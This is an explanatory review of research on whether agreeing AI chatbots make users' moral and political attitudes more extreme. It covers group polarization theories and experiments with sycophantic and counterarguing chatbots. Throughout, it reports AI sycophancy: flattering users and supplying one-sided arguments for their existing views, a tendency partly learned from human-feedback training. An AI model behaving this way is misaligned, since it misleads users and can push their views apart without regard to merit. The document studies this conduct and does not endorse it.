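# Does talking with an agreeing AI make moral attitudes more extreme?

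## What does it mean for a moral attitude to become more extreme?

A user tells an AI assistant that she thinks eating meat is wrong and asks whether her reasons hold up. The assistant agrees, adds two arguments about the suffering of farm animals that she had not mentioned, and praises her for thinking the matter through. The conversation may not change her view. It may also make her more opposed to eating meat, or make her surer that she is right without making her more opposed. Or she may come to see eating meat more as a question of right and wrong and less as a personal preference.

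Psychologists have long known that people who discuss an issue with others who share their view often come away holding it more strongly, an effect called group polarization. Talking one-on-one with an AI assistant that agrees may do the same. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) puts the weekly users of ChatGPT alone at one billion, and people ask AI assistants for life advice, among other things. Whether an agreeing assistant makes its users more extreme depends partly on how researchers define "more extreme", and experiments have defined it differently.

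### Extremity, certainty and moral conviction

In social psychology, an attitude is a person's evaluation of something, such as a food, a law or a practice. Researchers usually measure it by asking for a rating on a scale from strongly against to strongly in favour. Attitude extremity is the distance between that rating and the midpoint of the scale. DeMarree, Petty and colleagues (2020), in *Documenting Individual Differences in the Propensity to Hold Attitudes With Certainty*, give the example of rating Mexican food from −3 (very bad) to 3 (very good). Two people who answer 2 and −2 disagree about the food, but their attitudes are equally extreme.

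Attitude certainty is how sure people are that their position is right. Researchers measure it separately from the attitude itself, typically by asking how certain or confident the person feels. DeMarree and colleagues point out that people can hold a lukewarm attitude with great certainty and an extreme one with doubt. Someone who has concluded after years of thought that abortion should be legal early in pregnancy and illegal later may score near the middle of a scale and feel quite sure. A student who has just watched a film about slaughterhouses may call meat-eating an outrage but admit that a good reply could change his mind.

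People hold an attitude with moral conviction when they see it as a matter of right and wrong, not as a preference. In *The Psychology of Moral Conviction*, Skitka, Hanson and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers should not decide in advance which issues are moral, because people differ in which issues they see that way. For example, three people could give legal abortion the same rating on a scale of support for different reasons. One wants a protection she might need herself, which is a preference. Another follows her religious community's teaching, and a third thinks that fundamental right and wrong are at stake. To tell them apart, researchers ask how much a person's feelings on the issue reflect core moral beliefs, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). People who score higher also tend to believe more strongly that their position is objectively true, with a correlation of 0.50 in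 pooled data on 21 issues. Skitka and colleagues also describe moral convictions as comparatively resistant to the influence of peers and authorities.

These properties often rise together, but they do not have to. *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes* (Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues, 2022) shows this most clearly. In the last of its three experiments, 1,015 Americans read about algorithms that companies use to choose job applicants. Some read only a neutral description. Others also read either a moral argument against the algorithms (they are biased and do harm) or a practical one (they are costly and inefficient). Both arguments turned readers against the technology to a similar degree. Compared with the neutral description, the practical argument raised extremity by 0.44 standard deviations and certainty by 0.20, but lowered moral conviction by 0.20. The moral argument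 raised all three, moral conviction by 0.55, and its readers conceded less in a bargaining game played for real money. Measuring only extremity would have missed the most important difference between the arguments, which was their opposite effects on moral conviction.

People can also become more certain without taking a more extreme position. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, which mostly concerned economic decisions, people who leaned in opposite directions made more similar choices after consulting an assistant, and were more confident in them. Petty, Siev and Briñol (2023), in *Attitude Strength*, review several decades of attempts to reduce such properties of attitudes to a few underlying factors. No scheme has won general agreement, and they conclude that it is still best to treat each property as distinct. Finding that chatbots make people "overconfident" is therefore different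 from finding that chatbots make them more extreme. The preprint *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports the two outcomes separately.

### Movement on a scale

Suppose a survey asks people how far they agree that eating meat is morally wrong, from 0 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). The user from the opening case answers 70 before her conversation and 78 after it. Her extremity, which is her distance from the midpoint of 50, has risen from 20 to 28. If she had stayed at 70 but become more certain, her extremity would not have changed. If she had moved from 45 to 55, she would have switched sides, but her extremity would have stayed at 5.

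For society, the distance between opposing camps may matter more than any one person's distance from the midpoint. Camps diverge when the average gap between people who began on opposite sides widens, and converge when it narrows. For example, if one camp averages 70 on the same invented scale and the other averages 30, they have diverged if the gap is more than 40 points after members of both talk with an AI.

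| Invented outcome | First camp | Second camp | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversations | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| Convergence | 68 | 36 | 32 |
| Divergence | 76 | 25 | 51 |
| Persuasion in one direction | 64 | 24 | 40 |

In the last row both camps have dropped by 6 points. The AI has persuaded everyone a little that eating meat is acceptable, and the gap is what it was. But the second camp's extremity has gone up from 20 to 26, so an experimenter who recruited only meat-eaters would report that the AI made people more extreme. A researcher has to recruit both sides to tell polarization from ordinary persuasion. Conlon and Schwardmann did this by asking every participant, before any chat, which way he or she was leaning, and then comparing the average final choices of the two sides. (All of this concerns positions on issues. Political scientists use the term affective polarization for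 something else, warmth towards one's own political side and coldness towards the other.)

None of these movements is a mistake in itself. The midpoint of a scale depends on how the question is worded, and the truth isn't especially likely to lie there. People who demanded the immediate abolition of slavery in the eighteenth century held an extreme view for their time, and they were right. *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction* (Novak and Skitka, 2025) notes that strong moral conviction can protect people against obeying malevolent authorities but can also motivate political violence. Some of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks had a correct answer, such as the tax due on a given income, so they could check whether the assistant had made people more accurate, but attitudes to abortion can't be checked that way. A shift would be troubling if it had nothing to do with the merits,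 so that the same assistant would have pushed the same user just as far the other way had she started on the other side.

### Why the comparison group matters

Suppose an experimenter randomly assigns half the participants to a chatbot that agrees with them and half to one that argues against them. Afterwards, the average extremity is 24 in the first group and 18 in the second (the numbers are again invented). The chatbots had different effects, but the result fits three explanations. If participants would have averaged 18 without a conversation, agreement made attitudes more extreme and disagreement had no effect. If they would have averaged 24, agreement had no effect and disagreement made attitudes more moderate. If they would have averaged 21, agreement raised extremity by 3 points and disagreement lowered it by 3. Telling these explanations apart requires a third group that either has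 no chat or talks with the AI about something unrelated.

Kodapanakkal and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier study of moral and pragmatic rhetoric that had no control condition. Their own study used a neutral description as a control. The moral and practical messages about hiring algorithms left readers roughly three quarters of a standard deviation apart in moral conviction. Only the comparison with the control showed that most of this difference came from the moral message raising conviction, and a smaller part from the practical message lowering it.

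Research on chatbots can lead to the wrong conclusion if it lacks a no-chat baseline. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an assistant meant to resemble a consumer product, a version they had prompted to be more sycophantic, and a condition with no chat. The more sycophantic version left participants with opposing views further apart than the consumer-style version did, but not detectably further apart than people who had consulted no AI. Without the no-chat group, the results would have suggested that sycophancy drives people apart.

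A study that measures people before and after a conversation also needs a control group, because people's answers drift even when nobody tries to influence them. Without one, an experimenter would credit that drift to the conversation. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, asked 2,159 people to judge everyday moral dilemmas from Reddit and say how confident they were, then asked again a little later. In between, the control group only did a short task, choosing topics for the dilemma. In that group, 5.3 per cent of judgments weakened, meaning that the verdict flipped or the confidence fell. Among the group's judgments whose confidence still had room to rise, 8.6 per cent strengthened.

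Some researchers use a neutral AI as the baseline. For example, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares an affirming AI with one that presents several perspectives and takes no side, because affirmation and challenge may each have their own effects. This holds constant the experience of discussing the topic with an AI. But reading several perspectives may itself make people more moderate, so users of an agreeing AI could end up more extreme than the neutral group but no more extreme than if they hadn't talked with an AI at all.

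Ceiling effects are another difficulty. A person whose first answer is at the top of the scale cannot go higher, and any random variation in her second answer can only lower it. Such answers are common on moral questions. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, confidence was already at its maximum in more than half of the 4,318 judgments, so the researchers looked for strengthening only in the other 1,924. Ceiling effects also bias comparisons between an agreeing and a counterarguing AI, since people near the end of the scale have far more room to moderate than to become more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann checked for this and found that ceiling effects do not explain their result.

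### Sycophancy, and where it comes from

Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to affirm the user's views or actions whether or not they deserve it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe it as excessive agreement, flattery or validation. It is fairly easy to detect on factual matters, such as when an assistant endorses a wrong sum. Answers to moral questions can't be checked that way, so researchers have had to find other measures. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had people read conversations between users and chatbots and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Conlon and Schwardmann instead avoided having to judge who was right by sending the assistant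 the same problem twice, with the user leaning one way and then the other, and recording whether the arguments it raised changed sides too.

The distinction between flattery and one-sided argument matters for extremity because an assistant can compliment a user warmly and still mention the best objection to her view. It also matters whether the assistant was told to agree. In many experiments the chatbot is an agreeing AI, meaning that the experimenters instructed it to affirm the user's position. An ordinary assistant is given no instruction to agree or disagree, or is instructed to behave like a consumer product. It may still be somewhat sycophantic, though usually less so than a chatbot told to agree, and results from one do not necessarily apply to the other.

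A value-matched assistant shares the user's moral or political values, or a developer has adapted it to them, which is one form of personalization. It can still disagree with the user on particular points. For example, if a user opposes abortion out of concern for unborn life, an assistant matched to her could start from the same concern and still tell her that the law she favours would do little to reduce the number of abortions.

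Ordinary assistants agree with users as much as they do partly because of how developers train them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to pick the reply that sides with the user, the reward model learns to score such replies higher, and the assistant learns to produce more of them. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) cites experiments in which raters preferred sycophantic replies to correct ones at significant rates. Rehani and colleagues recount that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew one model update because the model had become too sycophantic.

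Researchers disagree about how deep the problem goes. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* argues that collecting more ratings cannot fix it, because a choice between two replies does not show whether the rater found the chosen reply better or just more agreeable. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), by contrast, proposes a change to the training procedure that stops agreement with the user's stance from rising, while keeping the assistant as close as possible to what ordinary training would have produced.

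## Why do like-minded people grow more extreme, and could one agreeing AI do it?

Research on group polarization began with decisions about risk. Stoner's master's thesis, *A comparison of individual and group decisions involving risk* (1961), compared the advice people gave on their own with the advice they gave after a group discussion. In a typical dilemma from this research, an engineer with a modestly paid job for life must decide whether to join a new company that pays better but may not survive. Participants choose the lowest chance of success, from 1 in 10 to 9 in 10, that the company should have for him to accept. After discussion, Stoner's participants recommended considerably more risk. Psychologists had expected groups to settle near the average of their members, so this "risky shift" prompted many follow-up studies.

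In some of those studies, discussing certain dilemmas made people more cautious. Groups generally moved further in the direction their members already leaned. In 1969 Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni found the same effect in political attitudes. They had 140 French schoolboys discuss statements about Charles de Gaulle and about Americans, in small groups that had to agree on a rating from −3 to 3. The average attitude to de Gaulle rose from about 0.9 to 1.2, and the average attitude to Americans fell from about −0.6 to −1.1, according to *Group-Induced Extremization*, a 1973 review by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude. The shift remained when the boys gave their own ratings again afterwards.

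In 1970, David Myers and George Bishop studied discussion of a more plainly moral subject, race. They grouped relatively prejudiced high school students together and relatively unprejudiced ones together, and had each group discuss racial questions without needing to reach agreement. On a scale from −9 to 9, the prejudiced groups moved from about −1.1 to −3.0 and the unprejudiced groups from about 2.9 to 3.4. The gap between them grew from about 4 points to 6.4, and the prejudiced groups accounted for roughly four fifths of the increase. Other students answered twice without discussing race in between, and their answers did not shift.

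In the best-known recent experiment, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, recruited 63 citizens from Boulder, Colorado, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. People met in groups from their own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the liberals became more liberal and the conservatives more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) adds that the opinions people gave anonymously also became more extreme, and more alike within each camp, so participants were probably not just going along with the group in public.

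### When the average moves but nobody becomes more extreme

*The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995) counts more than 200 studies that found group polarization. Many of the early ones measured a group's average position, which can become more extreme even if no member does. Lamm and colleagues illustrate this with four people who start at 5, 2, 1 and −2 on a scale from −5 to 5, for an average of 1.5. If the person at −2 moves to 0 and the others stay where they are, the average rises to 2. But the members' average extremity, measured as distance from 0, falls from 2.5 to 2.

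Lamm and colleagues suspected that much of the early evidence reflected a minority moving to the majority's side. They cited two data sets in which group averages became more extreme but individual positions did not. They also described a 1971 experiment by Myers and Bishop in which individuals did become more extreme. That experiment used only issues on which the participants already leaned clearly to one side.

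When a person chats with an agreeing AI, there is no dissenting minority to convert. The relevant studies are therefore those in which people who already agreed became more extreme, such as the Colorado experiment and the two studies by Brauer and colleagues.

### Persuasive arguments

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur developed the first of the two main explanations, persuasive arguments theory. On any issue, each person knows only a few of the arguments in circulation, and her attitude depends on the balance of those for and against. When people who lean the same way talk, they mostly voice arguments for their own side, and each hears some that are new to her.

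Suppose the pool holds 7 arguments that eating meat is wrong and 3 that it isn't. Four friends each know two arguments for the claim that it's wrong and one against, and between them they know all ten. If each person's attitude is the number of arguments she knows for the claim minus the number against, all four start at +1. If they share everything, each ends up with 7 for and 3 against, or +4. If they share only the arguments for, each ends up with 7 for and the 1 against that she already knew, or +6.

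The size of the shift depends on how people combine arguments. If attitudes followed the proportion of arguments in favour rather than the difference between the numbers for and against, sharing every argument would move each friend only from 67 to 70 per cent, and nearly all the polarization would have to come from the arguments they left out. Under either rule, friends who already knew all ten arguments would not move.

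There is good evidence that new arguments alone can polarize people. In several of Burnstein and Vinokur's experiments, people's attitudes became more extreme after they encountered new arguments, even though they didn't learn where other group members stood. Discussions among like-minded people are also as lopsided as the theory requires. In Myers and Bishop's 1971 study, 76 per cent of the arguments favoured the side most participants had initially preferred.

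### Social comparison

The other main explanation is social comparison. Many people like to see themselves as a little better than average by their group's standards. The psychologist Roger Brown wrote that to be virtuous is to be "different from the mean—in the right direction and to the right degree". In a group that values environmental protection, a member may think of herself as unusually green until she finds that everyone else is just as green. She may then take a stronger position to stay above average, and when every member does this, the group's average becomes more extreme.

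On this account, people need to know only where others stand, and some experiments support this. Robert Baron and Gard Roper showed in 1976 that people can polarize after seeing other people's positions, without any discussion. Chen and colleagues found something similar for moral judgments in their experiment with dilemmas from Reddit. Some participants saw what share of Reddit users agreed with their verdict, others saw how certain the users on each side were, and nobody saw any arguments. Among judgments that had room to strengthen, confidence rose in about 26 per cent in each of these groups, three times the share in the control group. Judgments also weakened more often, particularly when participants learned that many people disagreed with them. The experiment is therefore evidence about how certain people are, more than about how extreme their views are.

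Researchers argued through the 1970s about whether both explanations were needed. In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* (1977), Burnstein and Vinokur held that arguments were enough. They were replying to Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who thought that comparison motivates people to shift and that arguments make the shift easier. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 meta-analysis of 33 effects from 21 articles largely settled the matter. Both processes contribute, and arguments tend to have the larger effect.

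The two theories disagree most clearly about groups split evenly between two sides. Social comparison theory implies that the gap should widen, because people compare themselves with their own side and become more extreme. Persuasive arguments theory implies that it should narrow, because each side hears arguments it did not know. Vinokur and Burnstein created such groups in two experiments with 455 undergraduates, reported in *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* (1978). The two sides moved much closer together. Ordinary polarization also occurred, but it was small by comparison. The sides converged less on more popular topics, which fits persuasive arguments theory if people have already heard most of the arguments about them.

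### Deliberation that does not polarize

Discussion often does not polarize people when organizers give them balanced information and a moderator. The political scientists James Fishkin and Robert Luskin have run many "deliberative polls", in which a random sample of citizens reads a briefing with arguments from several sides, discusses the issue in moderated small groups and puts questions to experts who disagree. They have found that the groups do not consistently move further in the direction they started from. However, random samples usually produce groups with mixed opinions, so it is hard to tell whether the briefing or the mixture prevented polarization.

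In a Finnish experiment, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä separated people who favoured immigration from people who opposed it, and assigned them to like-minded or mixed groups (*Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?*, 2015). All the groups had moderators, background information and rules for discussion. The like-minded groups did not polarize, and people who had opposed immigration became, if anything, more favourable to it.

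Persuasive arguments theory can easily explain this result, since the background material supplied arguments that a like-minded group would not have raised on its own. Moderators may also have helped by making it easier for people with doubts to speak. The experiment did not test the two separately. Either way, agreement among participants did not make extremity inevitable. An assistant that shares the user's values but raises the best opposing arguments might therefore have quite different effects from an agreeing AI that leaves them out.

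### Mere thought

Attitudes can become more extreme without a group. Abraham Tesser found in the 1970s that just thinking about something can have this effect. In an experiment he published with Orrin Sadler in 1973, participants listened to a partner who came across as either likeable or unpleasant. Some then had time to think about the partner, while others did a distracting task. Those who had time to think liked the likeable partner more, and disliked the unpleasant one more, than those who were distracted.

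Tesser's explanation is that people who think about something gradually make their beliefs about it more consistent. They dwell on the features that fit their overall judgment and overlook the ones that don't. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong may spend ten minutes picturing crowded barns and never think of the small farm where she saw contented cows.

### Repeated expression

Stating an opinion may have a similar effect. In 1992 Downing, Judd and Brauer had people state their attitudes to political issues, stating some more often than others. The more often people stated an attitude, the more extreme it became. Brauer and colleagues then asked how much of group polarization might come from members stating their own views.

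Their first study is unusually relevant to chatbots, because people talked in pairs. It put 140 students in 35 groups of four, each made up of people on the same side of five political issues. Each student had 15 one-minute meetings with other members of the group. In each meeting, one student spoke for 30 seconds on an assigned issue while the other listened without replying, and then they swapped. The researchers separately varied how often a student spoke about an issue (from never to six times) and how often she heard about it.

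On the final questionnaire, where ratings could lie up to 14 points from the midpoint, students were more extreme on the issues they had discussed. After adjusting for where they had started, the averages were 5.8 points from the midpoint for discussed issues and 4.8 for the rest. Three estimates help explain the difference:

| What increased | Average change in extremity |
|---|---|
| Stating one's own view once more | 0.09 points |
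| Hearing someone else's view once more | 0.05 points (not statistically significant) |
| Hearing from one more person | 0.21 points (p = 0.051) |

So stating a view six times added only about half a point. Hearing from several people seemed to matter more than hearing from the same person several times, although that estimate fell just short of statistical significance.

The effect of speaking also varied widely between groups. To find out why, Brauer and colleagues transcribed conversations from 16 groups, half with a large effect and half with a small one. Repetition was linked to more extreme attitudes mainly in groups where members reused one another's arguments (a correlation of 0.62). This held after the researchers accounted for the quality of the arguments.

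A second study tested echoing directly. Groups of three like-minded students talked for 16 minutes, and one member of each group had secret instructions. In half of the groups, this member was told to reuse the others' arguments and credit them for making good points. In the other half, the member was told to avoid the others' arguments and not even say "Good point!" or "I agree!". Repeating one's own view was associated with a larger increase in extremity in the groups with an echoing member.

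In the older research, Brauer and colleagues' experiment on echoing, or reusing other people's arguments, is probably the closest to a conversation with an agreeing AI. Average extremity across all the groups rose from 8.4 to 8.9 points, but the experiment found no reliable difference in that rise between groups with an echoing member and groups without one. Echoing only changed how strongly repetition and extremity were related. One reason may be that students found it hard not to echo. In a sample of ten discussions, groups told to avoid it still reused one another's arguments an average of 6 times, compared with 11 in the echoing groups.

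### Social corroboration

People may also become more extreme because agreement makes them more confident. Someone with a tentative opinion often hedges by giving a moderate answer, and she has less reason to hedge once she learns that others agree. Robert Baron and colleagues called this social corroboration in *Social Corroboration and Opinion Extremity* (1996), and found that people who learned that others shared their opinions became more confident and more extreme.

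Corroboration and social comparison both start when people discover that others agree with them. Social comparison then depends on their wanting to stand out in the group, while corroboration depends on their treating the agreement as evidence. Unlike social comparison, corroboration makes people more certain before it makes them more extreme, so it could stop halfway and leave someone surer of the position she already held.

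### Biased assimilation

The last process concerns how people read evidence. In 1979 Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper recruited 48 students, half of them supporters of the death penalty and half opponents. Each student read about two studies of whether the death penalty deters murder, one finding that it does and one finding that it does not. Each side judged the study that supported its own view to be better conducted and more convincing. After reading about both studies, each side also reported holding its original view more strongly.

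The first finding, biased assimilation, has held up better than the second. Bardolph and Coulson (2018), in *The Role of Affective Involvement and Knowledge in Processing Mixed Evidence*, call it attitude congruency bias and treat it as one possible cause of polarization. But Lord, Ross and Lepper asked students how much their attitudes had changed, instead of measuring those attitudes on the same scale before and after, and students may be poor judges of that change. Someone who has just spent half an hour finding fault with the other side's study may feel more opposed but still give the same answer on an attitude scale.

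In 1993, Arthur Miller and colleagues compared people's own reports of attitude change with ratings taken before and after. Their participants also reported becoming more extreme, but the ratings did not show it. Deanna Kuhn and Joseph Lao found in 1996 that on most issues, new evidence did not polarize people. Where it did, thinking about the issue without any new evidence polarized them too.

More recent experiments also suggest that opposing arguments alone seldom make people more extreme. Velez and Liu (2024), in *Confronting Core Issues*, tailored arguments to each participant. According to Political Science Now's *What Drives Polarization*, paragraph-length arguments against participants' views either had no effect or made those views slightly more moderate. Attitudes clearly polarized only in the last two experiments, where the arguments were vitriolic.

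### What carries over to a chat with one AI

The persuasive-arguments explanation should carry over to AI most easily. Four friends can share only the arguments they know, but an AI can produce a dozen in a few seconds, including some that none of the friends would have thought of. In the meat example, say there are two users, Ana and Omar. Ana knows two of the seven arguments that eating meat is wrong and one of the three that it is not. Omar knows one argument that it is wrong and two that it is not. An agreeing AI gives each user every argument on their own side, while a balanced AI gives both users all ten.

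| User | Before | After an agreeing AI | After a balanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (thinks eating meat is wrong) | +1 | +6 | +4 |
| Omar (thinks it is acceptable) | −1 | −2 | +4 |

The agreeing AI makes both users more extreme, especially Ana, because her side has more arguments she hasn't learned yet. The balanced AI also makes both more extreme, but it moves their views closer together because Omar changes sides. Real people do not count arguments like this, and they often resist the ones they dislike. Still, the example shows that information from an AI can make people more extreme and reduce their disagreement at the same time.

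The effect should be weaker on familiar issues. Someone who has argued about abortion for twenty years has probably heard most of what an assistant could tell her. An assistant that only praised her reasoning would add no arguments, so on this theory it should not change her attitude.

Repeated expression should also occur in conversations with an AI, since people have to type something and an assistant that asks "What matters most to you here?" gets them to put their view into words again. Assistants also often begin a reply by restating what the user has said, as the echoing member did in the second study by Brauer and colleagues. But a user who writes one short question and reads a long answer has hardly expressed a view. A counterarguing AI may also prompt more restatement than an agreeing one, because users have to defend their views. If repetition were all that mattered, arguing with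 a chatbot could make people more extreme as well. An agreeing AI could still have a stronger effect, because it is more likely to echo users by adopting their arguments as its own.

Mere thought requires even less of the AI, because any chat about a moral question gives the user time to think about it, as does writing a diary entry. If an experimenter compares a chat with an agreeing AI about a moral question to a chat about holiday plans, any extra extremity might come from thinking about the question rather than from the AI's agreement. To separate the two, a better control would have people think or write about the same question alone.

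Social comparison seems least likely to carry over. An AI is not a member of the user's church or political party, so she has no standing in those groups to gain or lose by talking to it. Some users may still want to impress a chatbot, but it is not clear why that would make them more extreme if it praises them whatever they say. An assistant could still prompt comparison by telling a user that most people who share her values think the same. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, this kind of information changed people's confidence.

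Corroboration is harder to judge because its effect depends on how much weight the user gives the AI's agreement. Suppose she is 70 per cent sure of her view and asks a candid friend who agrees with 80 per cent of sound opinions and 40 per cent of unsound ones. If he agrees, she should become about 82 per cent sure. Agreement from an assistant that agrees with 95 per cent of sound opinions and 90 per cent of unsound ones should make her only about 71 per cent sure. A user who understood how sycophantic her assistant was would give its agreement very little weight, but many users may not know this, or may forget it during a friendly conversation.

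An AI is also a single source. In the first study by Brauer and colleagues, hearing from another person appeared to add more than hearing again from the same one, which suggests that an AI repeating its support ten times would have less effect than ten people each agreeing once. But an assistant can draw on the views of many writers, and a user may feel that she is hearing from all of them. The older research doesn't settle whether she would respond to the AI as one source or as many.

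Biased assimilation has little effect when an AI agrees with everything, because the user never has to explain away opposing evidence. It matters more when an assistant presents both sides. If Ana accepted only the points against eating meat in a balanced reply, and Omar only the points in favour, the same reply would move their views further apart. Judging by the studies since 1993, this is probably uncommon, at least when the reply is polite.

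### What each process predicts

Several of these processes could operate in the same conversation, and all except biased assimilation could make users of an agreeing AI more extreme. The processes differ in which conditions should strengthen or eliminate the effect.

| Process | Prediction for a chat with one AI |
|---|---|
| Persuasive arguments | Extremity rises with the number of supporting arguments that are new to the user. Praise without arguments does nothing. |
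| Social comparison | Agreement does little unless the AI tells the user where people like her stand. |
| Mere thought | Thinking about the issue alone works as well as talking with the AI. |
| Repeated expression | Extremity rises with how often users state their view, especially if the AI repeats their arguments back to them. |
| Social corroboration | Certainty rises before extremity, even without new arguments. The effect shrinks if users learn that the AI agrees with everyone. |
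| Biased assimilation | Opposed users move apart after reading the same balanced reply. |

Researchers could test most of these predictions with small changes to an ordinary chatbot experiment. For example, they could count how often users restate their position, or tell half of them that the assistant sides with everybody. In everyday use, the effects of arguments and corroboration are the hardest to separate, because an agreeing AI normally gives reasons and approval in the same reply. To separate them, researchers need one chatbot that gives supporting facts without approval and another that gives only approval.

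## Do people hold more extreme views after talking with an agreeing AI?

The most direct evidence comes from *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Steve Rathje and five colleagues that reports three experiments with 3,285 people. In the first version, from September 2025, brief conversations with an agreeing AI made political attitudes more extreme and more certain, while conversations with a counterarguing AI made them less extreme and less certain. The shifts were small, and the third experiment suggests that they came mostly from the chatbot's one-sided facts and much less from its approval.

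### Gun control, with three comparison groups

In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, had a short conversation with GPT-4o, a model made by OpenAI. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the four conditions:

| Condition | Topic | Instructions to the chatbot |
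|---|---|---|
| Agreeing | Gun control | Validate and affirm the participant's view |
| Counterarguing | Gun control | Question the participant's beliefs and open them up to other perspectives |
| Unprompted | Gun control | None |
| Control | Owning dogs and cats | Talk about pets |

Participants rated how much they agreed with gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the chat. The second experiment repeated the design with 1,019 people and a newer OpenAI model (GPT-5), but asked about abortion, immigration and universal healthcare instead. The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini, so the results do not depend on one company's model.

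The researchers also kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans roughly equal, so a rise in average extremity would be unlikely to come only from persuasion in one direction.

### How far attitudes moved

Iyer (2025), in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*, reports effect sizes, apparently from the first experiment. The agreeing AI raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04. The counterarguing AI lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the chat about pets. The 2.68-point increase is probably also relative to the pet chat. If so, the agreeing and counterarguing groups ended up about 5 points apart, and agreement accounts for slightly more than half of that difference.

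If these are points on a 100-point rating scale, the woman who first rated the wrongness of eating meat at 70 would end just below 73. A man who began at 30 and talked with an agreeing chatbot would end just above 27. The gap between them would grow from 40 points to about 45.

That change is small, but not negligible compared with the effects found in older research on groups. Nobody can be more than 50 points from the midpoint of a 100-point scale, so a rise of 2.68 points is about 5 per cent of the possible range. When Brauer and colleagues had like-minded students meet in pairs, the difference between discussed and undiscussed issues was about 7 per cent of the range. The comparison is rough because the issues, scales and people differed. Still, those students had fifteen short meetings with several people, while Rathje's participants had one conversation with an AI.

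Certainty can vary over a whole rating scale but extremity over only half of one, so the seemingly larger figure for certainty does not show that agreement affects certainty more.

Ceiling effects may also hide some of the change, since many Americans already hold strong views on gun control.

A shift caused by an agreeing AI is troubling in the sense described earlier almost by definition, even if every fact in the AI's replies is true. The AI argues for whatever view the user already holds, so a supporter of gun control would have heard the opposite case if they had started as an opponent.

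### The chatbot without instructions

The researchers expected the unprompted chatbot to make people more extreme too, but Iyer reports that it had no significant effect on extremity. Iyer infers that GPT-4o did not behave like a sycophantic chatbot in this setting. Or the unprompted chatbot may have had an effect too small to detect, since even a chatbot told to agree moved people by less than 3 points.

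Either way, the 2.68 points measure the effect agreement can have when someone instructs the AI to agree, not how ordinary ChatGPT conversations about gun control affected people in 2025. But a company could write a similar instruction into its product, and any user can tell an assistant to take their side.

### Would thinking about gun control have done the same?

The control group talked about dogs and cats, so some of the rise in extremity could have come from simply thinking about gun control. But thinking about it was not enough by itself. People in the unprompted and counterarguing conditions also thought about gun control, yet the unprompted group did not become significantly more extreme and the counterarguing group became more moderate. The unprompted condition is not a perfect substitute for having people reflect alone, however, because a chatbot that mentions both sides could cancel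 out an effect of thinking.

Participants may also have changed their answers without changing their minds. They rated the same issue twice in one sitting, before and after hearing a chatbot's opinion, and many could probably guess what the study was about. Someone who has just heard that her view is thoughtful and well founded may give a stronger answer because it now feels safer. Someone the chatbot urged to consider other perspectives may instead moderate her answer to seem open-minded. The attitude measures were all self-reports, and none tested whether people would act on their views, as Kodapanakkal and colleagues did with a bargaining game for real money.

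The third experiment gives some reason to doubt that people were only responding to encouragement or social pressure. If they were, a chatbot that only approved should have left them with more extreme views than one that only disagreed, but it did not.

### Facts and approval

For the third experiment, the researchers dropped the unprompted condition and split each of the other two political conditions in two. One agreeing AI supplied facts that supported the participant's view, and the other only validated it. One counterarguing AI supplied facts against the participant's view, and the other disagreed without giving any.

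When the chatbots supplied facts, people who had talked with the agreeing one ended up with more extreme views than those who had talked with the counterarguing one. Iyer reports no difference between the two groups when the chatbots supplied no facts. According to the preprint's abstract, one-sided facts drove the changes in both extremity and certainty, while validation drove how much people enjoyed the conversation.

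Persuasive arguments theory predicts this result. The result fits social corroboration less well, because under that theory agreement should make people more certain even without new arguments. Perhaps participants gave the chatbot's agreement little weight because they did not see the chatbot as an independent judge.

The result has two limits. First, it compares agreement with disagreement, so it would miss any effect that the two chatbots share. Suppose that validation raised extremity by 2 points because people felt confirmed, and that disagreement also raised it by 2 points because people defended and restated their position. The two groups would not differ, yet validation would have made people more extreme. Brauer and colleagues' work on repeated expression makes this more than a remote possibility. Comparing each chatbot with the pet chat would test for this.

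The other limit is that the chatbot that supplied facts probably gave approval in the same reply, since Iyer describes it as using facts to validate the user. If so, the experiment shows that approval alone has little effect, but it doesn't show that facts alone would have the same effect as facts with approval. People may take in supporting evidence more readily from a source that has just complimented them.

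*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026), a preregistered experiment, comes closer to separating the two. Participants used an AI search tool to read about ranked-choice voting, in which voters put candidates in order of preference. The researchers varied whether the information favoured or opposed the system and, separately, whether the tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. Slanted information strongly affected attitudes. Sycophancy had a smaller but statistically significant effect of its own.

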